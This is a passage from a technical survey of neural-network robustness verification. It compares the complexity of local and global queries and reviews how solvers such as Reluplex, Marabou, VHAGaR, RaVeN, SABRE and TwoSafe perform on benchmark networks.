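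This bound applies to both robustness questions. In a local check, the largest output in an L∞ ball is at one of its 2ᵈ corners, and linear programming finds the smallest. For the global question on all of ℝᵈ, some region with the steepest slope extends infinitely far, so it contains two inputs ε apart in the direction of fastest change. The largest change in output is therefore exactly ε times the Lipschitz constant. On a bounded domain this is only an upper bound, because the steepest region may lie outside the domain.

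With Euclidean distance, trying 2ᵈ sign choices is no longer enough, because the steepest slope can point in any direction. In August 2026, several groups independently proved that computing the Lipschitz constant for this distance is W[1]-hard in d. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) proves this for networks without biases in which every ReLU has at most nine non-zero integer weights. Das and colleagues prove hardness for Lp distances for every rational p strictly between 1 and infinity, and rule out running times of g(d) · Nᵒ⁽ᵈ⁾ under the ETH. They also mention an independent proof of the Euclidean case by an AI system.

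For a network without biases, the largest change in output when moving at most ε from the origin is again ε times the Lipschitz constant. The local question at the origin and the global question on the whole space therefore have the same answer for these networks, and the W[1]-hardness applies to both.

Unlike general ReLU networks, input-convex networks with one hidden layer allow useful approximations when d is small. A randomised algorithm by Shenmaier estimates the Lipschitz constant with relative error α, and its running time is (1 + 2/α)ᵈ multiplied by a polynomial. With five inputs, the exponential factor is about 4 million for an error of 10% and about 330 billion for an error of 1%.

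Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana show that the rate at which running time grows with accuracy has to depend on the number of inputs, d. No deterministic algorithm runs in time g(d) times a fixed polynomial in N and 1/α, unless W[1]-hard problems are fixed-parameter tractable. Das and colleagues report a faster deterministic method by Cao, Qi and Wang. Its running time depends on accuracy mainly through a factor of (1/√α)ᵈ⁻¹. Each additional decimal digit of accuracy multiplies that factor by 100 for five inputs and by 10 billion for 21.

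## Experiments: what solvers manage on local and on global queries

The lower bounds do not establish how much harder a global query must be than a local one, and their proofs use networks designed to be hard. Experiments on trained networks provide different evidence, but their results depend heavily on the solver, the time limit and the range of inputs. For example, "global robustness" can cover all possible images in one experiment and only a small box around a single image in another.

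### Two causes of slowness

In 2017, Katz and colleagues could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred neurons, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen. They explained that a global query uses two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and covers a wider domain, so their solver, Reluplex, can fix far fewer ReLUs in advance.

A solver has to branch only on undecided ReLUs, whose input can have either sign within the range of the query. Suppose a local query on a network with 300 ReLUs leaves 20 of them undecided, which allows about 10⁶ activation patterns. Adding a second copy of the network with equally narrow ranges gives 40 undecided ReLUs and about 10¹² patterns. Keeping a single copy but widening the domain until half of the ReLUs are undecided gives about 10⁴⁵ patterns.

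The two causes can occur separately:

| | Narrow range of inputs | Full domain |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | Local robustness at one input | Largest margin that a class reaches on any input |
| Two copies | Robustness for all nearby pairs in a small box | Global robustness |

Fukuda and colleagues measured how the number of undecided ReLUs in two copies of a network, with 2,068 ReLUs in total, grows as a perturbation may change more of the input coordinates. On average, 17 ReLUs were undecided when it could change an eighth of the coordinates, 36 for a quarter, 83 for half and 406 for all of them. Over the same range, their tool SABRE went from solving 41 of 45 problems to solving 24. Perturbing more coordinates thus multiplied the number of undecided ReLUs by 24, whereas adding a second copy with the same ranges can only double it.

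Local queries also vary greatly in difficulty. Katz and colleagues checked one of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks at five points, with perturbations of up to 0.018 and three tolerances for the change in the output. The median time for the 15 checks on one machine was about 13 minutes. At one of the points, Reluplex found a violation of the tolerance 0.01 in five seconds, but needed two hours to find one for 0.02 and more than ten hours to prove that there was none for 0.03. The smallest tolerance that holds at this point therefore lies between 0.02 and 0.03. Near this threshold, violations are rare or only just absent, so it is hard to find a counterexample or prove that none exists.

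### An exact solver for the full domain

VHAGaR (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) computes the minimal globally robust bound over all possible images by searching for the vulnerable input that the network classifies with the highest confidence. Given enough time, it finds the exact bound, up to the computer's precision.

VHAGaR translates both copies of the network into a mixed-integer program. Let a ReLU have input z and output y, and let l and u be known lower and upper bounds on z. If l is negative and u is positive, the program contains a variable a that is 0 or 1, and the constraints

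y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = z, so the ReLU is active. If a = 0, the first and third force y = 0. A ReLU whose bounds have the same sign does not need the variable a, so narrow ranges help this kind of solver too.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen add constraints that link matching neurons in the two copies. In their example, a perturbation blackens one pixel of a 4 × 4 image, and each of the four neurons in the first layer takes a different 2 × 2 block of the image as input. Three of these blocks don't contain the blackened pixel, so their neurons have the same values in both copies and each matching pair can share one yes/no variable. The fourth neuron gives the blackened pixel a positive weight, so its value in the perturbed copy can't be higher than in the original. VHAGaR carries such relations over to later layers where the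 signs of the weights allow it. Where they don't, it solves a small optimisation problem to check whether one neuron's value is always at least that of its match.

This method has less information to start from under an L∞ perturbation. Each pixel can rise or fall independently, so the input layer has no equal or ordered pixels.

Before the main search, an attack finds a lower bound on the answer. It starts from up to 10,000 inputs with a wide range of margins and uses gradients to change the inputs and their perturbations together, to raise each input's margin and keep its perturbed version in another class. The input margin of the best pair is the lower bound, and the solver can discard every branch that cannot exceed it. The attack also provides starting values for the yes/no variables. If a ReLU has the same state in more than 95% of the pairs found, the solver tries that state first.

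### Where the exact search finishes

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons on images of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects. They gave the solver three hours for each pair of original and target classes. At the end, the average gap between the upper and lower bounds was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou, the successor of Reluplex.

The following results are for handwritten digits and L∞ perturbations of up to 0.05, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The bounds are percentages of the largest margin that the class reaches on any input, averaged over pairs of classes. Marabou ran for the full three hours in all three cases.

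| Neurons | VHAGaR's bounds | VHAGaR's time | Marabou's bounds | Largest margin in the data set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57–58% | 3.9 minutes | 30–157% | 73% |
| 550 | 23–44% | 180 minutes | 3–181% | 30% |
| 2,077 | 25–25% | 4.9 minutes | 0–304% | 42% |

The number of neurons is a poor predictor of difficulty. The networks in the second and third rows both have two convolutional and two fully connected layers, but VHAGaR finished the larger one in five minutes and still had a gap of 21 percentage points on the smaller one after three hours.

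The difficulty also depends on the size of the perturbation, and larger perturbations can be easier. For the network with 550 neurons, VHAGaR took 1.2 minutes at ε = 0.5, but at ε = 0.1 it took 166 minutes on average and left a gap of 10 points. At ε = 0.5, the solver can choose x and x′ almost independently, and the answer was 98% of the class's largest margin.

The solver reached the time limit even on the network with 20 neurons for changes in contrast, which make the constraints quadratic instead of linear. But the remaining gap was less than half a percentage point for contrast factors between 1 and 1.5.

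Even a finished search may not give a useful result. The last column of the table gives the largest margin of the class on any image in the data set. For the largest network, the bound of 25% is below this maximum of 42%, so the guarantee covers some images. For the network with 550 neurons at ε = 0.1, the bound is between 49% and 59% but the maximum is only 30%, so for a typical pair of classes the guarantee covers no image in the data set. At ε = 0.05, three hours were not enough to determine whether it covers any.

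### What the speed-ups measure

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen report that VHAGaR was 130.6 times faster than Marabou. Marabou only checks whether the property holds for a given margin threshold δ, so they combined it with a binary search. The search can lower its upper bound only when Marabou proves the property for some δ. In all the comparisons on handwritten digits, the upper bound stayed above 100% of the class's maximum margin, so it gave no information about the network.

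This binary search was ineffective within three hours, but the comparison doesn't show how the two tools would compare on a single query with a fixed δ, which is the task Marabou performs. The ratio also depends on the time limit, because Marabou used all three hours in most cases and it is unknown how much longer it would have needed.

Removing VHAGaR's own components gives a better measure of what they contribute. With the linking constraints and the attack, VHAGaR was on average 78.6 times faster than with the plain mixed-integer program. That average covers six tests. In two of them, the perturbation changed only a 3 × 3 square of the image, and the speedups were 200 and 257. In the other four, the speedups were between 2 and 5, so the median across all six was about 4.4. The attack contributes a factor of 1.7 on average, so the linking constraints account for most of the two large speedups.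 They work best when most of the image stays the same. None of the tests used L∞ perturbations, so the average doesn't apply to the definition of closeness used in most of the complexity results.

### Bounding the difference between the copies

Many tools give up exactness for speed by computing ranges that are guaranteed to contain all possible values but may be too wide. For global robustness, the choice of which quantities to bound matters a great deal.

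For the example network ReLU(4x − 2) on [0, 1] with ε = 0.1, bounding the two copies separately allows their outputs to differ by as much as 2, although the true maximum is 0.4. Tracking the difference between the copies gives this exact value. The inputs differ by at most 0.1, so multiplying by 4 gives a difference of at most 0.4, and subtracting 2 from both copies does not change it. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(z′) always lies between 0 and z − z′, the outputs also differ by at most 0.4.

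Athavale and colleagues give an example with an even greater contrast. They run two copies of a small network on the same input, so the outputs must be equal. Each copy contains an undecided ReLU, for which the analysis has to add an error term. When the analysis treats the copies separately, these unrelated error terms don't cancel and the outputs appear to differ by up to 1, whereas tracking the difference between the copies gives 0.

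In 2022, Wang, Huang and Zhu applied this idea to global robustness with their interleaving twin-network encoding, which connects matching neurons in the two copies through variables for their differences. RaVeN, a tool that Banerjee, Xu and Singh published in 2024, carries bounds on these differences from layer to layer. Fukuda and colleagues explain that RaVeN uses the twin encoding's approximation for ReLUs and improves it with the bounds for the separate copies. For example, if matching ReLUs both have negative inputs, their outputs are both 0, however much the inputs differ.

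The approximation loses precision when z − z′ can have either sign. Suppose z − z′ lies between −0.4 and 0.4. The output difference lies between 0 and z − z′, but a linear program can't express this condition directly, because it changes form where the sign changes. RaVeN replaces it with two straight lines, one above and one below the possible values. At z = z′, these lines allow an output difference of up to 0.2, although equal inputs always give equal outputs. Such errors can build up over several layers. RaVeN never declares a non-robust network robust, but it is incomplete, meaning that it can fail to prove robustness where it holds.

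### Splitting on the sign of a difference

SABRE, which Fukuda and colleagues presented in August 2026, reduces this error with branch and bound, a method that divides a problem into cases until it can settle each one. Solvers for local robustness usually divide by whether a ReLU is active or zero, whereas SABRE divides by whether z ≥ z′ or z ≤ z′ for a pair of matching ReLUs. Once the order of z and z′ is fixed, linear constraints can express exactly that the output difference lies between 0 and z − z′. If a solution to the approximate problem looks like a violation, SABRE checks it by running the network on both inputs.

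Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. RaVeN ran first, and SABRE then ran on the problems where RaVeN failed.

| Task of the network | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Also solved by SABRE | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 121 |
| Digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 71 |
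| Digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 106 |
| Everyday objects | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 125 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 75 |

The two tools together solved 319 problems, or 39%. SABRE solved 204 problems beyond RaVeN's, while splitting on individual ReLUs solved 93 or 98, depending on how the tool chose the ReLU. The choice of the difference to split on also matters, since choosing it at random solved only 116.

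On the network for everyday objects, splitting on individual ReLUs worked better. The two methods that do this solved 28 and 31 additional problems, while SABRE solved 23. SABRE's whole disadvantage came from the smallest perturbations. At ε = 1/256, it solved 5 problems and the alternatives solved 16 each, while at ε = 3/256 it solved 8 and they solved 4 each. Fukuda and colleagues point out that small perturbations produce small differences, so splitting on the signs of those differences removes little error. They also found that this network has many more undecided ReLUs than the other convolutional networks, so each split has less effect.

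SABRE is also incomplete, because the sign of z − z′ does not determine whether either ReLU is active. For example, a network that computes ReLU(4x − 2) in two separate neurons and subtracts one from the other always outputs 0. For ε = 0.1, SABRE can establish that each neuron's output rises by between 0 and 0.4 when x rises by 0.1, but not that both rise by the same amount. Its constraints still allow an output difference of 0.4, so it can't prove robustness for δ = 0.3 however many signs it splits on. Splitting on whether the ReLUs are active would prove it.

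The large networks in the table don't show that SABRE outperforms VHAGaR, because SABRE's image problems cover a much narrower range of inputs. Their domain is a small box around one image, in which no pixel changes by more than 12/256, whereas VHAGaR lets every pixel range from 0 to 1. Within this box, SABRE uses two copies of the network to compare all pairs of images that differ by at most 1/256 to 3/256 per pixel. Only the collision-avoidance problems use the network's operating ranges as their domain, and that network has 305 neurons.

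### Confidence and larger domains

TwoSafe, which Athavale and colleagues introduced in June 2026, verifies global robustness under the definitions that use softmax confidence. It represents sets of inputs as zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all points formed by adding fixed vectors to a centre, each vector multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1.

The difficulty is to describe pairs of nearby inputs in this form. If x and x′ have completely separate directions, they can be as far apart as the domain allows. If x′ is x plus a separate perturbation, it can leave the domain, which causes the same false alarms as a doubled network without clipping. Athavale and colleagues therefore give the two inputs one direction in common and one small direction each. For the domain [0, 1] and ε = 0.1, they write

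x = 0.5 + 0.45s + 0.05t and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45s + 0.05t′,

where s, t and t′ are between −1 and 1. Neither input can leave the domain, and their difference is 0.05(t − t′), which is never more than 0.1. Every admissible pair has this form. For example, s = 1, t = 1 and t′ = −1 give the pair 1 and 0.9. A third zonotope then tracks the difference through the network, alongside the zonotopes for the two copies.

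In 2024, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues published an earlier method for softmax confidence, which used a specialised satisfiability solver and handled networks with up to 15 ReLUs. TwoSafe handles networks that are 500 ReLUs wide or have six layers of 50 ReLUs, with up to 561 inputs. These are the sizes of the largest networks and don't show what share of problems TwoSafe can solve. The test cases include a network that classifies particles at CERN and one that recognises human activities from wearable devices. TwoSafe's zonotopes still overestimate the possible outputs of undecided ReLUs, so an analysis can fail to prove a property that holds.

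VHAGaR found exact bounds for a network with 2,077 neurons in 2024, so Athavale and colleagues' statement that earlier global verifiers stopped at tens of neurons is too broad. VHAGaR uses margins instead of softmax, and margins can be encoded directly in a mixed-integer program. Athavale and colleagues' method had to approximate softmax with line segments, which may explain part of the difference in scale.

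Athavale and colleagues cite earlier results showing that the benefit of tracking differences also depends strongly on the property, especially for classifiers. Output stability concerns only the difference between the outputs, so a good bound on that difference is enough to decide it. A condition on labels or confidence also depends on the scores themselves, which a solver still has to bound for each copy.

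### Local and global queries on related networks

The collision-avoidance networks appear in both the local experiments of 2017 and the global ones of 2026. Katz and colleagues needed a median of 13 minutes for a local check, while SABRE and RaVeN together settled 109 of 230 global problems within seven minutes each. Global checks on networks of this size have clearly become feasible in some cases. But these results don't show how much computation a global check needs compared with a local one, because the solvers, computers and perturbation sizes all differ.

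The tests of VHAGaR compare local and global analysis on the same network. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also estimated the bound by analysing the neighbourhoods of individual images from a data set of 70,000. For brightness changes, they used a local verifier designed for them. On the network with 2,077 neurons and brightness changes of up to 0.25, the local analysis took about half a minute and gave a lower bound of 8% of the largest margin. VHAGaR took 65 minutes and placed the bound between 21% and 23%.

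The local queries were much faster partly because each has only one unknown, the change in brightness. The global query has 785, because all 784 pixel values are unknown too. The local analysis also missed inputs that a change in brightness can push out of the class even though they have more than twice the margin. The data set may contain nothing similar to these inputs, since VHAGaR considers all images, including meaningless noise. Whether that makes the local result misleading depends on which inputs an attacker can submit.

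To measure how much harder a global query is than a local one, an experiment would have to widen the domain while keeping the network, the solver and ε the same. Fukuda and colleagues come close to this when they count undecided ReLUs, but they vary how many coordinates a perturbation may change and use only small boxes.

### Do trained networks use few activation patterns?

Boetius and Leue note that global verification seemed infeasible in 2017 but that specialised methods have since succeeded. They suggest that this may be because networks in practice do not use their full combinatorial potential. If only a small share of the conceivable activation patterns occurs, branch and bound may need to examine few cases. They cite Hanin and Rolnick's 2019 paper "Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns".

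VHAGaR's result for the network with 2,077 neurons is consistent with this. Two copies of the network have more than 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ conceivable patterns. Even at a million linear programs per second, the solver could check only about 2²⁸ of them in five minutes, so it must have ruled out nearly all the patterns without examining them individually.

This could also happen if many patterns do occur. A solver can discard a huge group of patterns at once, whether or not they occur on some input, when a bound shows that none of them can improve on the best pair found so far. The two explanations can't be told apart by running times. The suggestion also doesn't explain why VHAGaR failed to finish on the network with 550 neurons, unless that network uses more patterns than one almost four times its size.

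The important number for a global query is how many pairs of patterns occur on inputs within ε of each other. A network with P patterns has P² pairs, but two inputs this close often have the same pattern or patterns that differ in only a few ReLUs. For example, take a network with one input and 100 ReLUs that switch at different points, dividing the line into 101 intervals. There are 10,201 ordered pairs of intervals, but if ε is shorter than every interval, two nearby inputs must lie in the same interval or in neighbouring ones, which leaves only 301 pairs. A global check of this network therefore has about three times as many cases as a local check over the same range, instead of 101 times as many. In networks with more inputs, each region can have many more neighbours, so the saving may be much smaller.
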